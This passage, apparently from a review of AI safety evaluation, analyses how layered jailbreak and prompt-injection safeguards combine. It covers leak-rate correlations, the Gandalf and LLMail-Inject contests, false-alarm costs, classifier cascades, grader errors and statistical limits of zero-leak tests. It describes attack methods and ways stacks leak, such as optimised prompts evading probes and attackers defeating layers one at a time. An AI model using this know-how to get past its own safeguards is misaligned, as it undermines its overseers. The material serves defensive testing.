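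Counting the behaviours that got past every layer has a milder version of the same fault. Two of the runs with no layers each succeeded on about 74% of the behaviours, and their φ was 0.62, so both succeeded on about 67%. This method would therefore predict a 67% leak rate for a stack of two layers that do nothing, when the true rate would be 74%. This seven-point error is about as large as the gaps for the four pairs.

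Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gaps to layers interacting once they are assembled. Interaction may explain part of the gaps, particularly for the refusal prompt and the perturbation vote, which change what the model does. But luck in the searches seems enough to explain most of them, because an attacker who faces the assembled stack needs only one search to succeed, while the prediction counts a behaviour only if six separate searches all succeeded. Either way, the prediction is too optimistic and the operator needs to test the assembled stack.

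None of the four pairs leaked less than its stronger layer did alone. This is weak evidence about pairs of effective layers, because three of the pairs consisted entirely of layers that had no measurable effect on the main attack, and the fourth had only one effective layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed report no test of an assembled pair that included the guard model.

The six layers together appeared to beat the best single layer, the perturbation vote, by eight points (57% versus 65%). The 95% intervals overlap, at 51% to 62% for the six layers and 59% to 70% for the perturbation vote, so the true improvement could be much smaller. An operator who relied on the separate runs would have expected an improvement of about 17 points.

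### The same stack around Llama 2

Llama 2 is harder to attack, and the main attack succeeded on only 15% of the behaviours with no layers. The seven-layer stack didn't leak once in 300 attempts. Without the guard model, the stack leaked 6.3%, so the prediction of 1.3% was again too low. The refusal prompt by itself leaked 5.3%, which means the other five layers added no visible protection.

On Llama 2, the perturbation vote had a leak rate of 50%, more than three times the 15% rate with no layer. Most of the increase came from the prompts. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the prompts optimised against the vote to the unprotected model, 42% of them worked, compared with 53% through the vote. The search against this layer had found better attacks than the search against the unprotected model, so the 15% figure had understated how vulnerable Llama 2 was. A leak rate from an adaptive attack depends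 on the quality of the search as well as the layer, so testers who want to compare layers should also run them all on the same prompts.

These models have about seven billion parameters and were three years old when the preprint came out. The attacks were single messages to a chatbot, with no tools, retrieved documents or account monitoring. Leak rates of 57% or 3% therefore shouldn't be read as estimates for any stack that protects a current model. The results also don't show whether stronger layers overlap less. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weak model on purpose, because φ can't be calculated for a layer that never fails and is unreliable for one that rarely does. The method therefore works least well on stacks with strong layers, which are the ones operators would most like to measure.

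### Gandalf

Public contests test layers against many people instead of one search program. In Gandalf, an online game from the security company Lakera, players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised version that 15,448 people played in October and November 2024. Players faced three defences on separate levels and then a final level that combined them. The table shows the share of sessions in which players succeeded when the chatbot was a general assistant.

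| Defence | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text check for forbidden words | 48% | 34% | 57% |
| Language model as checker | 85% | 44% | 61% |
| Detailed system prompt | 18% | 12% | 7% |
| All three combined | 19% | 0% | 22% |

On GPT-4, players beat the combined defence three times as often as the detailed system prompt alone, even though the combination includes that prompt. Only players who had already beaten all three defences could attempt the combined level, so they were a much more skilled group. Adding the other defences almost certainly didn't weaken the prompt. The same reversal appears in six of the study's nine combinations of model and task.

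Pfister and colleagues emphasise a different figure, which makes the combination look far stronger. They report that 2.9% of the players who reached the final level beat it in the general setting, and 6.3% and 6.4% in two narrower ones. These percentages match the number of players who solved the final level divided by the number who passed all the earlier ones. That calculation would count people who stopped before trying the final level as failures, which probably explains why the rates per session are so much higher.

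Pfister and colleagues also sent players' last prompts to all three defences, and only 14.5% set off all three. They take this as a sign that the defences catch different attacks. The figure is weak evidence about whether the defences miss the same attacks, since the other 85.5% includes any prompts that none of them caught. The researchers also warn that they put more work into some defences than others, so the game doesn't show which type is best.

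### LLMail-Inject

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest, run by Microsoft and others, in which teams tried to write an email that would make a simulated email assistant send a message without the user's permission. The teams knew which defences they faced and could try as often as they liked.

Teams faced four defences, both separately and together. A text classifier looked for injected instructions. TaskTracker, a probe, read a model's activations to check whether an email had diverted the model from the user's task. A language model acted as a judge. Spotlighting marked the emails as untrusted and told the assistant not to follow instructions in them. For each defence, the organisers calculated the share of teams attacking it that eventually succeeded. The figures below are for the hardest task, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant.

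| Defence | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% |
| Judge | 31.8% |
| All combined | 16.6% |

Combining the defences roughly halved the attack success rate compared with the best single defence. That is a larger benefit than in the jailbreak study, perhaps because every defence here stopped some attacks. But multiplying the four separate success rates predicts 4.4%, about a quarter of the actual rate. The comparison is rough, since teams chose which defences to attack and those that tried the hardest setting may have been the strongest.

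In a second round, the organisers strengthened the defences, and no team beat the full combination on GPT-4o-mini. They changed the classifier, the judge's instructions and several other things at once, so Abdelnabi and colleagues can't say which change was responsible.

After the contest, the researchers reran the detectors on the 25,323 first-round attacks that had made the assistant call its email tool. The judge caught 99.4% of them, but nearly a third of the teams had beaten it during the contest, because a team needs only one attack to work. Across all the tasks, teams that beat the judge made an average of 506 submissions before their first success, compared with 89 for teams that beat the text classifier. If each attempt had a fixed 0.6% chance of getting past a layer, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 115 attempts. Real attempts are not independent,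 but the catch rate per attack still doesn't measure the share of attackers who fail.

The replay also measures prompt overlap on a much larger sample than Yang's 560 actions. The team used two versions of TaskTracker, built on the models Phi-3 and Phi-4, and reports catch rates for each detector and for combinations of them, which is enough to work out the joint misses.

| Detectors | Joint misses predicted by independence | Joint misses measured |
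|---|---|---|
| Text classifier and TaskTracker (Phi-3) | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| Text classifier and TaskTracker (Phi-4) | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| Both versions of TaskTracker | 2.8% | 7.3% |
| Text classifier and judge | 0.24% | 0.4% |
| All four detectors | 0.007% | 0.2% |

The two versions of TaskTracker overlap the most of the first three pairs, with a φ of about 0.32. The text classifier works differently from TaskTracker, and its φ is about 0.07 with the Phi-3 version and 0.18 with the Phi-4 version. This fits Yang's finding that layers of different kinds share fewer misses. However, many of the attacks are variations on the same ideas by the same teams, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated attacks would.

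Even modest overlap in the attacks that pairs of detectors miss has a large effect when there are four detectors. If the detectors missed attacks independently, about two of the 25,323 attacks would get past all four, but the measured rate corresponds to about 50. The three extra detectors still caught roughly two thirds of the attacks that the judge missed.

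## What does each added layer cost in false alarms?

In use, each of the three extra detectors in the LLMail-Inject replay would also flag some harmless emails. A stack blocks any request that at least one layer flags. It therefore lets more attacks through when its layers miss the same ones, but blocks fewer harmless requests when their false alarms overlap.

Suppose layer A flags a share f1 of harmless requests and layer B flags a share f2. The stack flags f1 + f2 minus the share that both layers flag, which comes from the same formula as joint misses:

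stack's false-alarm rate = f1 + f2 − f1·f2 − φ·√(f1(1 − f1)·f2(1 − f2))

Here φ is the correlation between the two layers' false alarms, which a tester has to measure on harmless requests. If each layer has a false-alarm rate of 1%, together they flag 1.99% of harmless requests when φ is 0, about 1.5% when φ is 0.5, and 1% when φ is 1.

Ideally, an operator would choose layers that miss different attacks but raise false alarms on the same harmless requests. Such layers may be hard to find, because a layer that looks for something different will probably also raise false alarms on different requests. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* warns that a layer unlike the others adds more false alarms than a similar one would, because it refuses harmless requests that the others would have let through.

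### A million requests

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day, and 100 of them are attacks. Three layers each have a false-alarm rate of 1%, and together they catch all 100 attacks.

| How the false alarms overlap | Harmless requests blocked | Attacks as a share of everything blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All three layers flag the same requests | about 10,000 | 1.0% |
| The false alarms are unrelated | about 29,700 | 0.34% |
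| No two layers flag the same request | about 30,000 | 0.33% |

Independence is almost the worst case here, because layers that rarely raise false alarms seldom do so on the same request by chance.

The last layer's false alarms are easier to judge separately. Suppose the first two layers miss ten of the 100 attacks and the third catches six of those. If the layers' false alarms are unrelated to each other, the third also blocks about 9,800 harmless requests that the first two would have let through, or more than 1,600 for each extra attack it catches. That may be worthwhile if the attacks could kill people, but it hardly is if they only make the chatbot swear.

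Test sets can hide this problem because they usually contain a far higher share of attacks than real traffic does. If a stack blocks 95% of attacks and 3% of harmless requests, about 97% of the requests it blocks are attacks when half the test set is attacks. In the million requests above, about 0.3% of the requests it blocks would be attacks.

Computer security researchers know this problem from intrusion detection. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a small network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, it needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector that catches only 70% of intrusions still has 58% real alarms. But if the false-alarm rate rises to one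 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even when the detector catches every intrusion. Axelsson expected that a security officer would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

The same could happen to people who review the cases that an AI stack escalates. If the three layers with unrelated false alarms sent everything they flagged to reviewers, and each case took a minute, the reviews would take about 500 hours a day. That is a full day's work for more than 60 people, who would find at most 100 attacks.

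### Equal false-alarm budgets

Adding a layer usually raises both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. Lowering the cut-off of an existing layer does the same, so a comparison between a stack and a single layer is fair only if both have the same false-alarm rate.

Suppose one layer catches 80% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests, while a stack of three such layers catches 92% of attacks but may flag up to 3% of harmless requests. If the operator lowered the single layer's cut-off until it also flagged 3%, it might catch 90% of attacks by itself. Combining layers would then account for only two of the 12 points the stack gains, and the operator could get the other ten by lowering the single layer's cut-off.

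The tester can also hold the whole stack to the 1% false-alarm rate of a single layer. If the three layers' false alarms are unrelated, each layer can flag only about 0.33% of harmless requests, so it catches fewer attacks than it did at 1%. If all three layers flag the same harmless requests, each can keep its original cut-off.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the researchers compare Anthropic's probe, its separate classifiers and combinations of them, setting each cut-off so that the system as a whole refuses 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The advantage of combining the probe with a small classifier therefore doesn't come from extra false alarms on that traffic. However, the researchers chose the weights for each combination on the same attacks they used to score it, which favours the combinations. This probably made little difference for the best pair, since equal weights worked nearly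 as well.

Layers with the same false-alarm rate on one kind of traffic can have different rates on another. With thresholds matched this way on WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. An operator whose users are mostly chemists would need to repeat the comparison on chemists' questions.

### False refusals in the seven-layer stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed also sent two sets of harmless prompts to their seven layers around Vicuna. One was 100 prompts that JailbreakBench pairs with its harmful ones. The other was a sample of 400 from OR-Bench, a benchmark of how often models refuse harmless requests. The researchers counted a false refusal whenever a layer blocked a prompt or the model declined it, since the user gets no answer either way.

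| Layer or stack | JailbreakBench (100 prompts) | OR-Bench (400 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| No layer | 8% | 16% |
| Anomaly filter | 8% | 16% |
| Likelihood filter | 8% | 16% |
| Early probe | 15% | 17% |
| Perturbation vote | 20% | 31% |
| Middle probe | 26% | 25% |
| Guard model | 26% | 35% |
| Refusal prompt | 39% | 86% |
| At least one layer, each tested separately | 60% | 90% |
| Prediction if refusals were independent | 81% | 97% |
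| All seven layers assembled | 83% | 99.5% |

The model already refused 8% and 16% of the prompts with no layer in place, and the two filters added no refusals. The refusal prompt made the model decline many requests it would otherwise have answered.

Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that the layers tend to refuse the same harmless prompts, because the observed 60% is below the predicted 81%. However, the 81% counts the model's own refusals seven times, the same fault as in multiplying this stack's solo leak rates. If every layer's refusals include all of the model's own, counting those once lowers the prediction to about 68%. With only 100 prompts, the difference between 60% and 68% could be chance. On OR-Bench, the same correction lowers the prediction from 97% to about 92%, close to the 90% that at least one layer refused. The evidence that the layers' own false alarms overlap is therefore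 weak.

The assembled stack refused all 60 of the JailbreakBench prompts that at least one layer had refused on its own, and 23 others that no layer had refused. On OR-Bench it refused 398 of the 400 prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals mainly to the refusal prompt and the perturbation vote, because both change how the model answers. For example, the model might answer a question when given only the cautious instructions or only the slightly garbled wording, but refuse when given both. This is plausible but untested, because none of the four pairs they assembled contained both layers.

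The number of false alarms a layer adds, like the number of catches, depends on which layers are already there. The guard model alone refused 26% of the JailbreakBench prompts, one of the higher solo rates in the stack. But adding it to the other six layers raised refusals only from 82% to 83%, and removed nearly all the leaks. Adding those six layers to the guard raised refusals from 26% to 83% without measurably reducing the leaks.

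Both sets consist of harmless prompts that a safeguard could easily mistake for harmful ones, so these percentages don't describe ordinary traffic. They also can't show how layers combine around a very cautious model. With no layers, Llama 2 refused 50% of the JailbreakBench prompts and 88% of the OR-Bench prompts, and with all seven it refused every prompt in both sets.

### Cut-offs that don't carry over

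Alotaibi and Ahmed set the cut-offs of the filters and probes to block 1% of 805 general instructions. At that cut-off, the middle probe blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench and 15% of those in OR-Bench. An operator who relied on the 1% figure could have underestimated false alarms by a factor of 26.

The early probe shows one reason this happens. The researchers measured how often each probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, where guessing would give 50%. The early probe did so 64% of the time. It was much better at telling two collections of harmless prompts apart, at 87%. Such a probe responds largely to subject matter or style, so its false-alarm rate depends on what people ask about.

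A judge's false-alarm rate can change even when the actions it judges stay the same. Yang collected verdicts on the same 379 harmless actions several times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised false alarms on six of them in one collection and on 76, or 20%, in another. According to the records, the model version was the same both times, but the instructions, the batches and the way the judge received the actions were different. Its misses also fell from 38 to 21 of the 560 dangerous actions, so the judge was stricter overall, as if someone had lowered its cut-off.

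Yang found that the DeepSeek judge's false alarm rate fell from 8.5% to 3.3% between two collections, while its miss rate stayed at about 8%. The model version and the wording of the instructions may both have changed in between. A tester who measured only the judge's catch rate wouldn't have noticed any change.

### How cascades work

So far, every layer has had the power to block. In a cascade, a cheap layer examines every request and passes only the suspicious ones to a more expensive layer, which decides whether to block them. The average cost per request is:

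cost of the cheap layer + share escalated × cost of the expensive layer

If the cheap layer costs a tenth as much as the expensive one and escalates 5% of requests, the cascade costs 15% as much as running the expensive layer on every request.

A cascade also reverses how errors combine. It blocks a harmless request only if both layers flag it, but it lets an attack through if either layer misses it. If a lightweight first layer flags 5% of harmless requests and a more compute-intensive second layer blocks one in 100 of those, the cascade's false-alarm rate is 0.05%. A false alarm from the first layer uses some extra computation, but the user still gets an answer unless the second layer also flags the request.

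A cascade can catch only the attacks that its cheap layer escalates. If the cheap layer escalates 95% of attacks and the expensive layer catches 98% of those, the cascade catches 93.1%. Even a perfect expensive layer would raise this only to 95%. The operator therefore sets the cheap layer's cut-off low so that it misses few attacks, and accepts many false alarms from that layer as a result.

Overlap also has different effects in a cascade. If both layers miss the same attacks, the cascade loses no catches by not sending those attacks to the second layer. But the second layer can't correct the first layer's false alarms if it raises them on the same harmless requests. A φ that would count against two blocking layers may be harmless in a cascade.

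A layer that mostly detects subject matter is a poor choice for blocking requests, but it can work well as the first stage. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to check whether content concerns biology, and runs a more compute-intensive check only if it does. Harmless biology questions then take extra computation, but the first stage doesn't refuse them.

### Anthropic's cascade

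Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers read prompts and answers separately. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says these classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes three successors, all meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

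| System | Compute cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a smaller classifier first | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In the first cascade, the smaller classifier costs about a third as much as the larger one and escalates about 10% of traffic, so the first stage accounts for about 77% of the total cost. Updated models and more efficient software also contributed to the drop from 150 to 27.8, so the cascade design explains only part of it.

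The second cascade replaces the smaller classifier with a probe, which adds almost no computation because it reuses activations that Claude already computes while answering. The researchers estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about eight billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. Anthropic puts the added computation at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

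The 0.05% refusal rate comes from running the system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. Out of a million requests, the probe would escalate about 55,000 and the system would refuse about 500. If the probe blocked everything it flagged, it would refuse all 55,000. The 500 refusals would include any real attacks the system caught, so the false-alarm rate is at most 0.05%. The rate is low partly because the system covers a narrow group of dangers. A stack that also checked for fraud or prompt injection would probably raise more false alarms.

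Anthropic calls the final system's 0.05% refusal rate an 87% drop, which is correct relative to the 0.38% published for the original system. But in the newer comparison, the separate classifiers refused only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The two middle systems refused less than the final one. The strongest argument for the final system is that it uses about an eighth of the computation of the first cascade.

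The saving would be worth little if more attacks got through. Anthropic's testers looked for attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. They found two in 226,000 attempts against the single classifier, five in 569,000 against the first cascade and one in 198,000 against the second. If the second cascade were as vulnerable as the first, we would expect 1.7 such attacks, so finding one doesn't show that it is safer, and there is no sign that it is weaker.

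Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how much the probe limits the catch rate, because the researchers give no figure for the probe. For the first cascade, they say only that they set the first stage to flag the vast majority of their collected attacks. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, an earlier probe alone kept the attack success rate to about 1.4%, even at a cut-off that refused only 0.1% of WildChat. The deployed probe escalates far more traffic than that, so it should miss very few attacks of the kinds Anthropic has already collected.

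Results could differ for new attacks. The middle probe around Vicuna caught none of the prompts that the automated search had optimised against it, although Anthropic argues that internal activations are much harder to manipulate than a model's final output. That search could check every candidate prompt against the probe, which Anthropic's users can't do, and Vicuna is a much weaker model. If an attacker found wording that kept the probe's score below the cut-off, the request would never reach the Haiku classifier.

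## Which counting rules change the results?

Two testers with the same logs can report very different catch rates if they disagree on what counts as a catch or as one attack.

### Escalations

In Yang's test of agent actions, the OpenAI judge allowed or only warned about eight of the 560 dangerous actions and escalated another 47 to a human reviewer. Counting escalations as catches gives the judge a miss rate of 1.4%, the lowest of any layer in the study. Counting them as misses raises the rate to 9.8%, close to the Opus judge's 10.9%. The other layers each escalated at most 17 of the dangerous actions, so the choice affects their miss rates much less.

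Yang lists five conclusions that changed with the counting rule.

| Result | Escalations count as catches | Escalations count as misses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI judge's solo miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| φ between its misses and another judge's | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers when paired with another judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Actions it catches that all three Claude judges miss | 21 | 13 |
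| Comparisons in the largest collection where a rule layer and a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Yang describes all five as reversals, though some are only changes of degree. In every case, counting escalations as catches made the OpenAI judge look better. In an older set of verdicts on the same actions, whether the rule layer added more catches than a fourth judge also depended on how escalations were counted. The rule layer added 68 catches and the fourth judge added 21 when escalations counted as misses, but they added 20 and 22 when escalations counted as catches.

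An escalation should count as a catch if a reviewer reads every case before the action runs and always recognises the dangerous ones, and as a miss if nobody reviews the case and the action goes ahead. Most organisations with reviewers are somewhere in between, and their reviewers are another layer with its own miss rate. If reviewers wrongly approved one in five of the 47 escalated actions, about nine would get through along with the original eight, for a miss rate of 3.1%. Yang had no data on reviewers and so reports both counts.

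Some systems hold an escalated action until somebody approves it, so an escalation stops an attack even if nobody reads it. It also stops any harmless action the judge escalates. A tester who counts escalations as catches therefore also has to count escalations of harmless actions, as false alarms or at least as work for reviewers. Otherwise a judge that escalated everything would get a perfect score.

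### Graders

Jailbreak tests also usually rely on another language model, called a grader, to decide whether the tested model's answer was harmful. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared 6,474 pairs of grader calls with identical text. In 4.7% of the pairs, the grader gave different verdicts on whether the attack had succeeded, even with the randomness in its output turned off.

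Random grading errors make layers look more independent than they are. Alotaibi and Ahmed graded one run of their experiment twice, and the average φ between the two sets of labels was 0.93, even though the responses were identical. Two layers that leaked the same responses could therefore seem to differ slightly. To reduce the problem, the researchers took the majority of five judgments and gave identical responses the same label.

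The grader also refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, and these refusals were concentrated where attacks had succeeded. A second grader from another developer judged all 240 and found 167 harmful. Counting the refusals as "no breach" would have understated the main attack's success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for every layer except the guard model, which blocked nearly everything before it reached the grader. This would have made the weak layers look better and the guard model, the one strong layer, look less valuable.

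One of the researchers then labelled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. Most were hard cases, where the grader had refused to judge or its five judgments had disagreed. Of the 618, 402 were breaches according to the automated labels and 494 according to the researcher. Using the researcher's labels would raise the layers' leak rates by up to six percentage points. One person's judgment is also imperfect, but the researcher gave the same label 93% of the time when relabelling a sample later. Errors of this size are too small to explain the gap between the guard model's 3% leak rate and the 74% with no layer, but they could easily change the order of the other six layers.

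Results can differ far more between kinds of grader. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored eight attacks on three open-weight models. One attack, which translates the request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a grader that only looks for refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to a language model that applies written criteria. Many of the answers contained no refusal but didn't help the attacker. Of 50 that the team read, 31 only translated the request back into English.

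No fixed correction would convert one grader's scores into another's. A third grader, a trained classifier, scored the translation attack at 62.7%. It scored DeepInception, an attack that hides the request in a story, at 0%, while the language model scored that attack at 37.3%. If a tester takes two layers' leak rates from different publications, the difference between the rates may come from the graders rather than the layers.

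### Which model gave the verdict?

Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for the Opus judge, but the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of the 50, the only sign of the switch was the model name recorded with each response. The cause is unknown, though 12 of the switches followed a refusal.

The switches left Opus 4.8 judging 79% of the dangerous actions in the cloud-services collection, 50% in the largest collection and 32% in the third. A difference in the Opus judge's results between collections could therefore come from the actions or from the model. For example, the judge missed only one of the 87 dangerous cloud actions, but that result mostly reflects Opus 4.8.

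Yang had planned to use only the verdicts from whichever Opus version answered most batches. That would have left complete results for 279 of the 560 dangerous actions, so Yang kept all the verdicts and also reported each version separately. The φ between the rule layer's misses and the judge's was 0.05 for Opus 5 and −0.07 for Opus 4.8, so the finding that these layers rarely miss together holds for both.

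A change of version can have a much larger effect on a solo rate. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 38 and 21 in its two collections. An operator whose settings say only "Sonnet" could therefore get a very different solo rate after an update. Yang recommends recording which model answers each call, since the name in the settings may not identify it. For example, all requests for "deepseek-chat" went to deepseek-v4-flash.

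### Leaked labels

A test is also invalid if the layer's input reveals the correct label. With the human-written descriptions, the DeepSeek judge missed no attacks in the cloud collection, and its false alarms fell from 22.4% of harmless actions to 8.6%. A stricter judge would have missed fewer attacks but raised more false alarms, so when both error rates drop together, the tester should check whether the input gives away the label.

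A tester who checked only the largest collection would have missed the leak, because the same kind of description barely changed the judge's miss rate there. The rate was 10.5% without the description and 10.2% with it.

A judge can also receive information without the tester knowing. Yang found that the software running the Claude judges had added a list of the research project's note titles to their instructions. The titles named the system under test but gave no labels. Yang collected the verdicts again without the list, and 93% to 98% of the hits and misses on the cloud collection stayed the same.

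The choice of cases can also make a test easier. A human annotator relabelled 224 candidate actions for the cloud collection, which excludes the 31 whose new labels differed from the originals. Excluding them makes the labels more reliable but removes unclear cases, which are probably the hardest for layers to classify.

### Tests that the layer has already seen

Yang's rule layer missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of the two collections its team had used to tune or patch it, but 52.9% of those in the cloud collection.

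The patches seem to explain little of this gap. When Yang reanalyzed the largest collection with the unpatched rules, the results differed by one dangerous action out of 344. The subject matter is a more likely explanation, since the default rules don't cover cloud services. But Yang could check the patches' effect only because an unpatched release still existed.

After a team uses an attack to repair a layer, that attack can still test the repair, but it can no longer help measure how often the layer misses new attacks. An unbiased score requires cases that were not used to write the rules, choose the cut-off or word the judge's instructions. The extra rules for cloud services that Yang tested met this standard because they were developed on other cases.

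### One attacker, many tries

Suppose ten attackers each send 100 prompts and ten of the 1,000 prompts get through. The leak rate per prompt is 1%, but the share of attackers who succeeded is 10% if one attacker sent all ten successful prompts and 100% if each attacker sent one.

| Unit | What counts as a leak | What the rate is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | This prompt gets through | Comparing layers on the same inputs |
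| Behaviour | At least one prompt gets this kind of harmful help | Estimating what a persistent attacker can obtain |
| Conversation | Harmful help appears at any turn | Testing attacks spread over several messages |
| User | This person succeeds at least once | Estimating how many attackers get what they want |

Jailbreak researchers usually count behaviours rather than individual tries. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that under the standard measure, an attack scores the same whether it succeeds on the first query or the last one allowed. The number of tries can therefore affect the result as much as the quality of the attack. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance of success per try becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success over 90 independent tries.

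Changing how many responses each attack could collect also reversed a ranking in these experiments. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat DeepInception on Vicuna by 32 percentage points when it could collect up to 25 responses and DeepInception only one. When both could collect at most five, the rewriting attack lost by 50 percentage points. The rewriting attack also searched differently in the two comparisons, so the number of responses may not be the only cause.

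Nguyen and colleagues also asked Llama 2 the same 50 harmful questions without any jailbreak. With one response per question, the language-model grader found no successes. With 100 responses per question, it found at least one success for half of the questions. However, some of the responses were incoherent, and more responses also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. A grader that wrongly marked one in 100 harmless responses as a success would find at least one false success for 63% of questions with 100 responses each.

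Real attempts by one attacker aren't independent. An attacker who learns from failures gets better, while one who keeps sending slight variations of a blocked prompt may never succeed. Success also depends on the target behaviour, which in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment accounted for 69% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded.

Their 300 attempts per layer consisted of three tries at each of 100 behaviours, so they provide less information than 300 unrelated attacks. With m tries per behaviour and a correlation of ρ between tries, a standard approximation is:

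equivalent number of independent attempts = total attempts / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The correlation between runs on unprotected Vicuna was 0.62, which makes the 300 attempts equivalent to about 134 independent attempts. The published 95% interval for the leak rate with no layers, 69% to 79%, treats all 300 as independent. For a claim about harmful behaviours in general, the interval should be about 50% wider, or roughly 67% to 81%.

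Dependence can also help an attacker get past several safeguards. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one hidden factor decides every attempt in a campaign. Suppose there are two layers, and 1% of attackers know a trick that defeats both, while nobody else can defeat either. Each layer tested alone lets through 1% of attackers, so multiplying the rates predicts that the pair will let through 0.01%. The pair actually lets through 1%, because anyone who gets past one layer gets past both. More tries wouldn't help the other 99% of attackers.

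The same paper calculates an upper limit on the risk that an AI agent completes a dangerous task over many attempts, given that it failed every test. The task has four steps, and testers start the agent ten times at each step without seeing any success. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, testers can be 97.5% confident that its risk of completing the task in a campaign of 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps the steps it has completed, they can make the same claim for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that the agent's chance of success at a step never rises above its level in the tests, whatever it has learned.

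If a stack gives the same refusal whichever layer blocks a prompt, an attacker may have to defeat all the layers at once. If the replies reveal which layer blocked the prompt, the attacker can work on the layers one at a time. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* cites earlier research in which attackers defeated a set of safeguards by breaking its stages one after another.

### What a test with no leaks can support

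If a stack's true leak rate is p, the chance that it stops n independent attacks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A test with no leaks rules out, at 95% confidence, any leak rate for which this chance is below 5%. The upper limit is therefore:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, gives this formula and warns that trials that share a setup or operator may not be independent. Attacks that share an author or template may not be independent either.

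With no leaks in 560 attacks, the leak rate could still be as high as about 0.5%. The table shows roughly how many independent attacks a tester needs to support a lower rate at 95% confidence.

| Leaks in the test | To support a rate under 1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| One | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| Two | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

The tester has to choose the number of attacks in advance, because stopping when the results look good makes the catch rate seem better than it is. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of how to test automated control systems, notes that the number of tests needed grows quickly as the observed failure rate approaches the target.

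The seven-layer stack around Llama 2 had no leaks in 300 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit on the leak rate would be 1%. But they consisted of three tries at each of 100 behaviours, and if the three tries at a behaviour always had the same outcome, the limit would be 3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed reasonably report that they found no successful attack within their search budget, rather than a leak rate of zero.

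Finding no joint misses is also weak evidence that layers are independent. In the collection used to tune Yang's rule layer, each pairing of the rule layer with a judge caught all 129 dangerous actions, but the lower 95% limits for these pairs were only 1.4 to 1.6 multiplication-equivalent layers.

These limits apply only to attacks like those in the test. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) partly addresses this problem by setting an upper limit on the chance that the next case will reveal a new kind of failure. The calculation uses the number of kinds seen exactly once, because many one-off failures suggest that others remain undiscovered. The limit holds only if future cases come from the same source as the test cases, which may not be true with a new attacker.

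Strong attacks can provide more evidence than a larger number of weak ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a clean result on 520 fixed prompts. This result raises the odds of a 0.5% harm rate over a 1% rate by a factor of about 14, but it raises the odds of a 0.05% rate over a 0.1% rate by a factor of only 1.3. If a team of expert attackers would break 90% of weak systems but only 10% of strong ones, a single failed campaign would raise the odds that the system is strong by a factor of nine. If the team would break both kinds equally often, its failure would not change those odds.

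Each layer's solo miss rate is fairly easy to estimate, but multiplying the rates together can greatly understate how often attacks get past the whole stack. With escalations counted as misses, Yang's five layers had miss rates of 13.9%, 9.8%, 13.6%, 10.9% and 19.1%. Their product predicts a leak rate of about 0.004%, or one in 26,000 attacks. But two of the 560 dangerous actions got past all five layers, a rate of 0.36%, about 90 times the prediction. Even the bottom of the 95% interval, 0.04%, is more than ten times that predicted rate. If the layers had caught those two actions, the test would still have ruled out only leak rates above about 0.5%. Supporting a rate of one in 26,000 would take about 78,000 independent attacks with no leaks.

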